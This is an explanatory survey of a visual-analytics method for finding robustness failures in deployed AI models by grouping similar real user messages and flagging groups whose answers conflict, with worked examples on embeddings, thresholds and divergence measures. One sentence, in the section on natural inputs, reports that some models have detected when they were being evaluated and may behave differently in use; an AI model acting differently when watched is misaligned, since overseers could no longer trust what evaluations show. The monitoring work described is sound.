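# Finding robustness failures in deployed AI models by grouping similar real inputs that get different outputs

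## What the method looks for and why it is needed

A deployed model is a trained AI model that serves real users or runs in a real system. The busiest ones answer billions of messages a day, and their operators can read only a small fraction of them. Some errors show up as inconsistent answers, as when two users ask the same question in slightly different words and the model answers yes to one and no to the other. One method for finding these errors uses real user messages. An algorithm groups similar messages, a program measures how much the model's answers disagree within each group, and a human analyst looks first at the groups with the most disagreement. The method belongs to visual analytics, the field that combines computation with interactive displays so that people can explore datasets too large to read.

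A natural input is one that arose in use, not one that a tester made or altered. Algorithms compare natural inputs through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the inputs, so that similar inputs get nearby lists. A group, which many papers call a "cluster", is a set of inputs that an algorithm has put together because they are similar. Divergence is how much the model's outputs differ across the inputs in a group.

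A robustness failure is a wrong output that results from a change in the input which should not have changed the answer. So there has to be an error, and the irrelevant change has to be its cause. Definitions in the literature vary in how much of this they include. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes robustness as the ability to keep predictions stable when the input varies, which is a matter of consistency alone. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, also require accurate answers however the user phrases the question. Their formal version adds up three quantities, here in slightly simplified notation:

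L(LLM(X), Y) + α · L(LLM(X′), Y′) + β · d(LLM(X), LLM(X′))

X is an input and Y its correct answer, and X′ and Y′ are the altered input and its correct answer. L is a penalty for wrong outputs, d is a distance between the model's results on the two inputs, and α and β are weights. A robust model keeps the sum low even under the worst alteration. Only the first two terms use the correct answers, so an operator who has a log of inputs and outputs but no correct answers can calculate something like the third term, such as divergence. A person still has to decide whether any of the outputs is wrong.

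Suppose a shop's website has an AI assistant that answers 30,000 messages in one month. Six of them ask whether the customer can return opened headphones. The assistant answers yes to three of these ("Can I return headphones I've opened?", "are opened headphones returnable", "I opened the headphones, can I still send them back?") and no to the other three ("headphones open, return possible?", "Do you take back headphones once the box is open?", "want to return my headphones, already opened them, ok?"). The shop has a single rule for opened headphones, so an analyst who doesn't know the rule can still conclude that three of the six customers got a wrong answer.

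Language models can give different answers to the same question when its wording changes. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked several models questions of legal interpretation, phrasing each question nine ways with the same content, and recorded whether the model judged an item "covered" or "not covered". Every model was inconsistent across the phrasings, and even reversing the order of the answer choices could affect the judgment. The researchers wrote the phrasings themselves, but in a log of real use, someone first has to find messages that are similar enough to compare.

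### Why reading at random fails

The obvious alternative, reading a random sample of the log, will usually miss rare failures unless the sample is very large. If a fraction p of the answers is faulty and a reviewer reads n of them from a log much larger than the sample, the chance of seeing at least one faulty answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one answer in 10,000 is faulty and the reviewer reads 200, the chance is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The reviewer would have to read about 6,900 answers for a 50% chance of finding at least one failure, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

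*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a more general form of the same calculation, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), in which each query has its own probability pᵢ of producing the unwanted behaviour. The paper addresses the difference in scale between testing and use. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 2% chance of appearing in a review of 200 answers, but a more than 99.99% chance of reaching at least one user over 100,000 messages. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, the same failure rate would produce 250,000 faulty answers a day, and a person reading one message per second without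 sleeping would need 79 years to read a single day's messages.

For the shop, the chance of catching the problem by random reading is even lower than 2%. Suppose the three wrong answers about headphones are the only errors among the 30,000, which is again one in 10,000. A reviewer who samples 200 answers has about a 2% chance of drawing one of the three. But a polite, fluent "no, we can't accept those" looks normal on its own, and a reviewer who does not know the returns rule will pass over it. Such a reviewer would notice a problem only after drawing both a yes and a no from the same six messages, and the chance of that is roughly 2% of 2%, or one in 2,500. Grouping puts the six messages and their answers side by side, where the reviewer can see the contradiction within a minute.

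This matters because reviewers of live traffic often lack an answer key. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to list barriers to monitoring models after release. These include people being unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of a system at scale, and correct labels for live data that arrive late, are expensive or never arrive. Workshop attendees suggested having a second AI model review the outputs. This removes the limit on volume but does not supply the returns rule, and an automated judge that sees one answer at a time is in much the same position as the human reviewer.

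### The proposal by Yang and colleagues

*Foundation Models Meet Visualizations* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how visualization and foundation models can help each other, proposes searching natural inputs for similar ones that get different outputs. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many tasks.) The proposal is in section 5.1.4, among research opportunities in model evaluation. Visual analytics for machine learning was already a sizeable field by then. Earlier that year, *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) had reviewed 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 and sorted what the systems do with data into six tasks: present, explore, assess, compare, generate and improve.

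Yang and colleagues describe two ways to find robustness problems. In the first, a tester deliberately alters inputs and compares the model's responses in a display, which can also help the tester choose which inputs to alter. The second starts from a large number of inputs from real use. There are too many to examine by hand, so they suggest displays that let an analyst explore and filter "a set of similar inputs that produce diverse outputs". They call pairs of similar inputs with conflicting outputs "anomaly pairs". The headphones group contains nine such pairs, since each of the three yeses conflicts with each of the three noes. After finding a pair, the analyst does a what-if analysis, changing one feature of an input and rerunning the model to see whether the output changes. Google's What-If Tool allows this for simpler models.

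Yang and colleagues describe the second route in seven sentences, as a research suggestion, and neither built nor tested a system for it. They do not specify how to decide that two inputs are similar, how to score the diversity of outputs, or what the display should look like. They write that such anomalies "often" signal robustness issues but give no figure for how often, and the method's value depends heavily on that figure. If nine out of ten disagreements were harmless, the analyst would again be reading mostly good answers.

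The first route has since led to working software. In *VisMoDAl*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a visual analytics system that shows how corrupted inputs affect models that handle both images and text, and evaluated it on image captioning with case studies and quantitative measurements. Later surveys do not seem to have pursued the second route. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Crafting Narrative Visualization* (2024) cites the 2023 survey for its two-way division of the field, and Zhang and colleagues organise their account of robustness research by the type of altered input. The tool in *Beyond One Output* (2026) is closer to the second route, because it shows where many outputs of a language model diverge and lets the user compare prompts. However, it is meant for practitioners refining prompts and settings, not for searching a log for conflicts that nobody suspected.

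### The steps from log to failure

A working version of the second route would need roughly seven steps.

1. The operator collects inputs and outputs from the log, in the shop's case one month of messages with the assistant's answers.
2. An embedding model turns each input into a list of numbers. The six headphones messages should get lists that lie close together, although their wording differs.
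3. A clustering algorithm places nearby inputs in groups, as Anthropic's Clio does with a chatbot's real conversations.
4. A program compares the outputs within each group and calculates a divergence score. Three yeses and three noes are as far apart as six yes-or-no answers can be.
5. The program ranks the groups by this score, perhaps adjusted for their size or for the harm a wrong answer could do. This is triage: deciding which groups a person should examine first.
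6. A display presents the top groups, often beside a projection, which is a flat map of the embeddings that tries to keep similar inputs close together. The analyst opens a group there and reads the messages.
7. The analyst checks whether the inputs really ask the same thing and which of the outputs is wrong, and then uses what-if analysis to look for the detail that changed the answer.

An error in an early step carries through to the later ones. If the embedding model places "headphones open, return possible?" among questions about opening hours, computing divergence scores will not correct the mistake.

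### Natural inputs and altered inputs

The first route is the better developed of the two largely because altered inputs are convenient. A tester who starts from a benchmark knows the right answer and knows exactly what changed. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took eight benchmarks and applied typos, extra spaces, added context and paraphrases that were meant to leave the correct answer alone. In checks on a sample, 99.8% of the cases kept all the information that the question needed. Average performance still fell by as much as 21% or so. Because every question appears under many alterations, they can also split the variance in correctness into two parts:

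Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Here Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question and P is the alteration. The first part is the variance that arises because some questions are harder than others, however they are worded. The second is the variance that arises when the answer to the same question goes from right to wrong as the question's surface changes, and it made up to half of the total variance for a given model. The variance in a log of natural inputs can't be split this way, because each of the six customers sent only one wording and nobody has marked the answers.

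Using generated variations makes a test less realistic. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write their paraphrases, which lowered most models' scores very little. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, lost 0.4 points on average to the worst type of paraphrase and 6.5 to the worst word-level change, such as typos or odd spacing. (OpenAI's GPT-5 was an exception and lost 5.7 points to paraphrase.) Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with rewording, or that a language model asked to paraphrase may tidy the question into standard wording and so make it easier. If the second explanation is right, tests that rely on machine-written paraphrases will overstate how well a model copes with questions written by people.

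Some evidence suggests that people's own wording is harder for models than machine-made changes. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that decide for each question whether to look up documents before answering. Twelve annotators reworded 600 questions, twice each. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the human rewordings flipped the decision to look something up in up to 55% of cases. In one setting, accuracy on questions that require several facts fell from 59.2% to 43.4% with human rewordings, slightly below the 45.8% with machine-made spelling errors. The human rewordings were shorter than the machine-made ones, and the model assigned them a much lower probability, which suggests they were unlike its training text.

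A tester can plan alterations such as typos, synonyms and missing commas, but would be unlikely to plan one of these rewordings. The original question was which of two films had the director who was born earlier. An annotator changed it to "Who was born first director of", followed by the two titles. By its fourth search, the system was looking for a Korean director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, which is an Ethiopian film. Strictly speaking, the answer to the reworded question is also a person rather than a film, so even a careful rewording by a human can change the question slightly.

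Jang and colleagues conclude that current robustness tests have a "realism gap". They acknowledge that their own data closes it only partly, because annotators who rephrase an existing question may write differently from users who ask their own. The 55% is therefore good evidence that human phrasing matters, but weaker evidence of how many conflicts an operator would find in a real log.

Another advantage of natural inputs is that the logged outputs come from actual use. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. However, reviewing logs raises privacy concerns. Customers include personal details when they write to a shop or a chatbot, and attendees at the workshops asked how anyone could review system logs without exposing those details.

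The operator also can't choose what the log contains. A tester can write nine versions of any question, but the shop has only the six headphones messages that customers happened to send, and these differ in length, punctuation, word order and tone all at once. Nobody can tell from the log alone which difference changed the answer from yes to no. What-if analysis gives the analyst some of the tester's control. For example, the analyst can rewrite "headphones open, return possible?" as a full sentence, with nothing else changed, and run it again.

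## When two real inputs count as similar

The operator has to choose what makes two messages similar before an algorithm can group them. Researchers have used at least five kinds of similarity, and only one of them guarantees that conflicting outputs for similar messages include an error.

| Kind of similarity | Two inputs are similar if | A similar pair with different correct answers |
|---|---|---|
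| Small distance | few of their words, pixels or measurements differ, or differ by little | "Can I return opened headphones?" and "Can I return unopened headphones?" |
| Closeness in time | they arose within a short interval | two video frames, one before and one after a dog runs out of view |
| Same topic | they concern the same subject | "How much do the headphones cost?" and "How long is the headphones' warranty?" |
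| Same meaning | a reader would take them to ask the same thing | "Are you open now?", sent at noon and at midnight |
| Same correct answer | whatever is right for one is right for the other | none |

If two inputs have the same correct answer and the model gives them conflicting outputs, at least one output is wrong. Under the other definitions of similarity, the model may have responded correctly to a real difference between the inputs.

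An algorithm has no access to correct answers, so it has to calculate one of the other kinds of similarity as a substitute. How good the substitute is depends heavily on the data.

### Small distances

For inputs that consist of a few measurements, such as weather readings, the simplest similarity is the distance between the numbers. One existing score for the robustness of a single prediction looks for the nearest input that gets a different output:

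minimise d(x′, x) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one, f the model and d a distance. The further away x′ is, the more robust the prediction is supposed to be. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) showed that this score is not a valid measure of robustness to the noise and measurement errors that occur in ordinary use. Suppose a fog-prediction model changes its output if the temperature reading rises by 1 degree or the humidity reading by 3 points. The nearest changed input is the one with the higher temperature. But if the thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree and the humidity sensor is often off by 5 points, a humidity error is more likely to change the output. Scher and Trügler instead model the likely errors separately for each application and estimate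 the probability that one of them changes the prediction. Their method relies on random sampling and only suits inputs with few features, so it would not apply directly to chat messages.

The equivalent for text is to count changed words. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) defined a sentence's neighbours as natural-sounding sentences that differ from it by at most a set number of words and need not keep its meaning. Even with models trained to resist synonym swaps, for about 96% of test sentences they could find a neighbour where swapping one synonym for another, such as "movie" for "film", flipped the model's judgement. Reaching that neighbour took 1.3 word changes on average. This is a good reason to look beyond a fixed test set, but counting changed words is not a good way to group logged inputs, since replacing "bad" with "great" in a film review changes only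 one word but reverses the meaning.

### Neighbouring video frames

Closeness in time is a better guide, at least in video, where the correct label seldom changes within a third of a second. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, used this to test image classifiers on naturally occurring changes. They picked a random anchor frame from each video and took up to ten frames on either side of it. Four expert annotators compared the anchor with each neighbour, seeing only one pair at a time because people can miss large changes when they watch a whole sequence. They rejected a pair if the label was wrong, if there was significant motion or a significant change in background or blur, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They reviewed doubtful pairs together, and kept a pair only if a strict majority called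 it similar.

They went through 71,660 pairs and accepted 81%. This left 3,139 sets of near-identical frames, 57,897 images in all, from two video collections called ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. Shankar and colleagues then scored 45 classifiers by their worst frame in each set:

accuracy = 1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all frames b in set i

N is the number of sets, yᵢ is the correct label for set i, and L is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A classifier is counted as correct on a set only if it labels every frame correctly. The median drop in accuracy from the anchor to the worst frame was 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid and 10 on YouTube-BB. The most accurate classifier's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on ImageNet-Vid and from 92.9% to 84.7% on YouTube-BB. Adding noise or blur to the training images did not help much. Object detectors,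 which also have to locate the object, did badly too. One correctly labelled a fox in the anchor but labelled it a sheep in a nearby frame.

The worst-frame score is strict, which Shankar and colleagues give as the main reason earlier work on video found a loss of only about 3%. The score also depends on the size of the set. A classifier that gets each frame wrong 1% of the time, independently, would get every frame right in only 82% of 20-frame sets. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a worst-case score still tends to make large groups look worse than small ones.

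An operator who had grouped these frames by time alone, with no human review, would still have found mostly real errors. Closeness in time was far from a perfect guide to similarity, and the annotators threw out 19% of the neighbouring pairs. But Shankar and colleagues found that this review reduced the drop by only 1.8 points on ImageNet-Vid (from 16.2 to 14.4) and 1.1 on YouTube-BB, so nearly nine-tenths of the drop remained.

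Those classifiers are now old. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, a 2024 pilot study, tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, on a related set called ImageNet-P. Each sequence shows one image under a series of small artificial changes, such as noise, blur or tilt, and the score reflects how often the prediction flips. CLIP was less stable than standard image classifiers. Its larger versions did better than its smaller ones. One of the larger versions had a mean flip rate of 76.8, compared with 113.7 for a small one, where lower is better and scores can exceed 100. CLIP dates from 2021 and the changes are artificial, so this is weak evidence about how current vision models would do on real video.

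### Comparing embeddings

Customers' messages have no such helpful order, since two that arrive a second apart may have nothing in common. Operators usually compare their embeddings instead, by cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A · B means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. ‖A‖ is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

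In a small example with two numbers per embedding, "Can I return opened headphones?" gets (3, 4), "headphones open, return possible?" gets (4, 3), and "What time do you close?" gets (4, −3). All three embeddings have length 5. The first two messages score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, and the first and third score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. Real embeddings have many more numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tests 24 models whose embeddings have between 384 and 4,096.

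Two inputs count as similar if their score is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the two messages about headphones count as similar and the one about closing time does not. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but separates more messages that belong together.

Changing the similarity threshold cannot fix a wrong ranking of questions. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains this for semantic caches, which store a model's answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Like the grouping method, a cache relies on the assumption that similar questions have the same correct answer. For a stored question k and a threshold τ, the cache accepts every question q for which cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ, where E is the embedding model. Suppose a question that needs a different answer scores at least as high as one that the stored answer fits. Then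 every threshold that accepts the second question also accepts the first. The shop has this problem if "Can I return unopened headphones?" scores closer to "Can I return opened headphones?" than "headphones open, return possible?" does.

### Opened and unopened

Word overlap can be a poor measure of whether two inputs should get the same answer. "Can I return opened headphones?" and "Can I return unopened headphones?" may need different answers, yet they share four of their six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67. "Can I return opened headphones?" and "headphones open, return possible?" mean roughly the same thing but share only two of seven, or 0.29.

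Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that people typically reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's examples, the average word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements. Frias then audited a deployed program that compared rewritten instructions with the originals and was supposed to raise an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning or the 15 that were faithful. The 56 all scored above 0.83, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

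Adjusting the threshold would not have helped much. Frias tried five thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95, taken from existing software and vendor advice, on nine configurations of embedding models and two tasks. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for random guessing, had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.70.

However, the embeddings do capture some of the difference between reversals and paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best configurations ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time. An operator can't control word overlap this way in a log, because customers choose their own words. Frias's evidence is also limited to ten pairs per condition in each comparison, labels from a single annotator, and an audit of one deployed system.

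*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also found that most general-purpose embedding models did not score a reworded headline about polar bears and obesity as much closer to the original than the headline's negation was. People had rated the reworded version 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the original. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to fix this by further training embedding models on sets of sentences, written by a language model, that differ in negation and hedging. Any such fix needs testing on text from other writers, because when Frias replaced the audited program's embedding model with one of the best in the comparison, it still did no better than chance on separately written instructions.

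### A changed dose

Changed numbers cause at least as much trouble as negation. In Frias's audit, a negated instruction scored as further from the original than a faithful rewrite about half the time. On the separately written set, a rewrite with a changed quantity or unit did so only about 7% of the time, and one that changed "must" to "should" did so 12.5% of the time.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings capture differences between numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake, so the question's embedding should be closer to that of the first answer. Across 13 embedding models and 18 number formats, accuracy averaged 54%, against 50% for guessing. Models built on large language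 models averaged 56% and older designs 51%. Average accuracy was 62% on decimals such as 0.8 but no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers.

Newer models do not seem to have solved this. Opitz and Michail tested whether measurements that are closer in quantity have closer embeddings. In the two models they examined most closely, 2.5 litres was closer to 7.5 litres than to 3 litres, probably because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. One of the two also failed to place "nine liters" close to "9 liters". On average, the 24 models ranked pairs of quantities correctly 68% of the time, and the best one 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger and more recent models were not clearly better. A correction trained on top of the embeddings raised the average only slightly, so the weakness does not come only from how the similarity score weights the numbers in each embedding.

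Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant receives three questions about whether a child can take 2.5 ml, 3 ml and 7.5 ml of a syrup. If the embeddings of these questions behave like the ones for litres, the algorithm will group 2.5 ml with 7.5 ml rather than with 3 ml. The assistant may then correctly approve 2.5 ml and warn against 7.5 ml, and the display will show a conflict even though both answers are right.

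### One question in two languages

When inputs are in different languages, the usual mistake is to separate ones that belong together. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) took 1,500 sentences in 18 languages and compared each sentence's embedding with those of its translation and an unrelated sentence in its own language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of comparisons. The embeddings came from language models with no extra training for comparing texts, so the figure is probably higher than an operator would see with a model trained for that task.

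Purpose-built models have the problem too, to different degrees. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a content moderation system, measured the average cosine similarity between English sentences and their machine translations. The average was 0.85 for Malay with one embedding model and 0.35 for Tamil with another. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that most of the search models it tested favoured documents in the language of the query, including one otherwise strong at searching across languages.

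An embedding model with a low score between languages can still be useful for other tasks. In the *LionGuard 2* tests, the OpenAI model that gave the best moderation results had weaker scores for Malay and Tamil than two of its competitors. A moderation system trains a classifier on top of the embeddings, and the classifier can learn to ignore the language, but the grouping method uses the embedding distances directly. If the shop's assistant accepts opened headphones from customers who write in English and refuses them from customers who write in Tamil, the messages may land in two groups that are each consistent, which hides the conflict.

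Translating every message into one language before embedding it would be an obvious remedy, though translation errors would then enter the groups.

### Choosing a threshold for real questions

Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025), in *TweakLLM*, tested an existing semantic cache on pairs of questions that people had written on Quora and that human annotators had marked as duplicates or not. At a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the cache's matches were wrong. Reducing this to 3% required a threshold of 0.97, at which the cache found only about a fifth of the true duplicates.

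A wrong match in a cache sends a customer the wrong answer, but in a search for failures it only takes an analyst a few seconds to read. Missing a match is worse, because it can permanently hide a failure. A fairly low similarity threshold therefore suits the search, as long as the false conflicts don't make the real ones hard to find.

The 10% is probably too low for a real log, because the Quora pairs were already closely related questions with a clear form. *InstCache* (2024) ran the same caching software on English messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At a threshold of 0.95, the software reported a match for 17.7% of messages. *InstCache* then used another language model to check the matched pairs, and concluded that matched messages could not be relied on to have the same meaning.

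*vCache* (2025) found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily, so its cache learns a separate threshold for each stored question. A grouping method could also learn different thresholds, such as a strict one for questions about doses and a loose one for questions about opening hours, but it would first need examples of correct and incorrect matches.

Real logs contain many messages that are close enough to compare. Cheema and colleagues split each of two chatbot datasets in half and searched one half for neighbours of the messages in the other. In one dataset, 68% of those messages had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and in WildChat 40% did. Some of these neighbours were exact repeats.

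### Same topic, different detail

The vector embeddings described so far mostly capture topic. Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROMPT2BOX*, argue that this makes them poorly suited to finding a model's weaknesses, because two prompts on the same topic can differ greatly in how specific they are, and more specific prompts are usually harder. Their example is a model that does well on "writing a romantic story" and badly on "writing a romantic adventure story". An algorithm that groups the two together will wrongly report a weakness in writing romantic stories.

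Cosine similarity can't show which of two prompts is the more specific, because it gives the same score in both directions. Bhuiya and colleagues therefore represent each prompt as a box, a region with a position and a size, in a space with many dimensions. General prompts get large boxes and specific prompts get small ones, ideally inside the boxes of the general prompts they fall under. The degree to which prompt a falls under prompt b is

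p(b | a) = volume of the overlap of a and b / volume of a

If the box for the adventure story has a volume of 2 and lies entirely inside the box for romantic stories, which has a volume of 10, then p(romantic | adventure) is 2/2 = 1 and p(adventure | romantic) is 2/10 = 0.2.

To compare the two approaches, Bhuiya and colleagues arranged 500 prompts in trees, with broad groups at the top and narrow ones at the bottom. A language model judged prompts lower in the tree to be more specific than similar prompts higher up in 68.3% of cases with boxes and 52.7% with vectors, where chance would give 50%. The box trees also contained 7.7% more groups with low average scores, or 13.5% more on a measure that gives large groups extra weight.

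Bhuiya and colleagues acknowledge that these are proxy measures, and no experts checked whether the extra groups were real weaknesses. In both trees, the model handles neighbouring prompts only slightly more alike than prompts paired at random. Its scores on neighbouring prompts differed 9.3% less than its scores on random pairs in the vector tree, and 12.9% less in the box tree.

Boxes might still help the shop. "Can I return opened headphones?" and "Can I return opened headphones from the clearance sale?" share a topic, but the right answer may well be yes to the first and no to the second. One box inside another would show the analyst that one message has an extra condition. However, Bhuiya and colleagues tested boxes on response quality, not on conflicting answers.

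### The case against embedding neighbours as a standard

The measurements above show embeddings making mistakes that better models might one day avoid. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object to the standard itself. Researchers had borrowed from image recognition the idea that a model is robust if its output stays the same for every input within a small distance:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

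In language, x is the embedding of a text and ε is the size of the neighbourhood. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska make three objections. Most points in the neighbourhood don't correspond to any words, so a model can fail the test on inputs that nobody could write. The neighbourhood also leaves out most paraphrases. Swapping single words can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice" but not into "an enjoyable thriller". Finally, the neighbourhood can include opposites, because embeddings often place words that appear in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", close together. A model that judges film reviews would then have to get one of them wrong to count as robust.

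The objection about points without words doesn't apply to a log, where every point is a message that somebody sent. The objection about paraphrases is probably weaker now, because it concerned embeddings of single words and current models embed whole sentences. Frias's results show that the objection about opposites still holds.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness instead. They start from a linguistic rule R, such as negation or paraphrase, that turns a text s into a set of new texts. A model is robust to the rule if its average performance on the new texts is at most a small amount τ below its performance p on the original:

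E[p′] ≥ p − τ

Here p′ is the performance on a new text. The formula compares correctness rather than outputs, so if the rule is negation and "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good", a robust model has to change its answer. In the paper's experiments on film reviews, models that were robust by the older definition failed on more complex language of this kind.

The definition requires an oracle, an ideal judge that always knows the correct answer and rejects texts that don't belong to the task. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suggest that people can act as the oracle when a language model generates the new texts. An analyst working from a log has an easier job, because they only have to judge whether two messages should get the same answer. For the six headphones messages, the analyst checks that every customer asks about opened headphones and that none mentions a clearance sale.

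## When two outputs count as different

Once an algorithm has grouped the messages, a program has to measure how much the answers in each group disagree. If the answers are yes or no, the program only has to count them. With free text, a second model usually has to judge which answers mean the same thing, and it makes mistakes. Even a perfect comparison doesn't show whether the wording of the messages caused the disagreement, because many models can give different answers to the same message.

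### Labels and scores

When a model outputs labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", two outputs differ if their labels differ. Let pₖ be the share of a group's outputs that have label k. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measure disagreement among a model's answers to rephrased questions in four ways:

- whether there are at least two different labels
- the share of the most common label
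- the chance that two outputs drawn at random have different labels, 1 − Σ pₖ²
- the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is 0 if all the labels agree and rises as they become harder to predict

For six yes-or-no answers, these give:

| Answers | Two or more labels | Largest share | 1 − Σ pₖ² | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six yeses | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five yeses, one no | yes | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
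| Three yeses, three noes | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Checking for two or more labels doesn't distinguish a lone exception from an even split, and it is more likely to flag large groups than small ones. The other measures also depend on group size, though less obviously. In the headphones group, nine of the 15 pairs conflict, a share of 0.6, while 1 − Σ pₖ² gives 0.5 because it allows the same output to be drawn twice. Multiplying 1 − Σ pₖ² by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of outputs in the group, gives the share of conflicting pairs. For a group of two conflicting outputs, this raises the score from 0.5 to 1.

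Many classifiers output a number, which the system compares with a threshold. Suppose a moderation model scores messages from 0 to 1 and the system blocks those above 0.5. Two similar messages that score 0.49 and 0.51 get different labels although their scores are almost equal, while two that score 0.55 and 0.98 are both blocked despite the much larger gap. An operator who logs the scores can look for similar inputs with different labels and for similar inputs with very different scores.

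Language models also produce numbers of this kind, namely a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measure the gap between two prompts with the same meaning as

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)|

where y is the next token of interest, normally the correct answer, h₀ and h₁ are the model's internal representations of the two prompts, and π is the probability. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the gap is log 2, or about 0.69. This can reveal that a model is close to changing its answer before it does so. However, companies that sell access to a model don't always disclose the probabilities, and an operator may have only the text.

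### Sorting free text by meaning

"Yes, you can send them back" and "Opened headphones are fine to return" give a customer the same information in different words, but a program that compared the strings would report a conflict.

One alternative is to embed the outputs and measure the distance between them. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) did this for nine older models on ten tasks, each with five sets of 15 equivalent prompts. The mean distance ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo. Li and colleagues meant the measure to register tone and structure as well as content, so these distances don't measure how often outputs contradicted each other. A curt yes may be closer to a curt no than to a friendly yes. Embeddings also handle negation badly, in outputs as in inputs.

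Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead put two answers in the same class if each entails the other, meaning that whenever either is true, the other must be too. To judge this, they use either a general language model or a smaller one trained to recognise entailment.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the sorting procedure:

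1. The first answer opens a class.
2. The program compares each new answer with one representative of every existing class, checking entailment in both directions.
3. If the new answer matches a representative, it joins that class. Otherwise it opens a new one.

When ten answers fall into two classes, using representatives takes far fewer comparisons than checking all 45 pairs. But the classes can depend on the order in which the answers are compared, because an entailment model may match answer A with B and B with C but not A with C.

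Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting classes:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in class c. The original version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counts work about as well, so an operator who has only the output text can use counts instead.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" used entropy over the meanings of sampled answers to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It sampled ten answers per question and measured how well the entropy predicted errors, mainly by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy reached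 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old, but the gain comes from ignoring differences in phrasing, and newer models also phrase the same answer in different ways.

Longer answers need to be split into claims before they are compared, because two paragraphs can agree on most points and conflict on one. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the entropy over these answers and the original claim. Regenerating the whole paragraph would not have worked, since one version might describe the person's family where another described their job. If the shop's assistant explains returns, refunds and postage in one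 message, splitting the message into claims could expose a conflict about postage alone.

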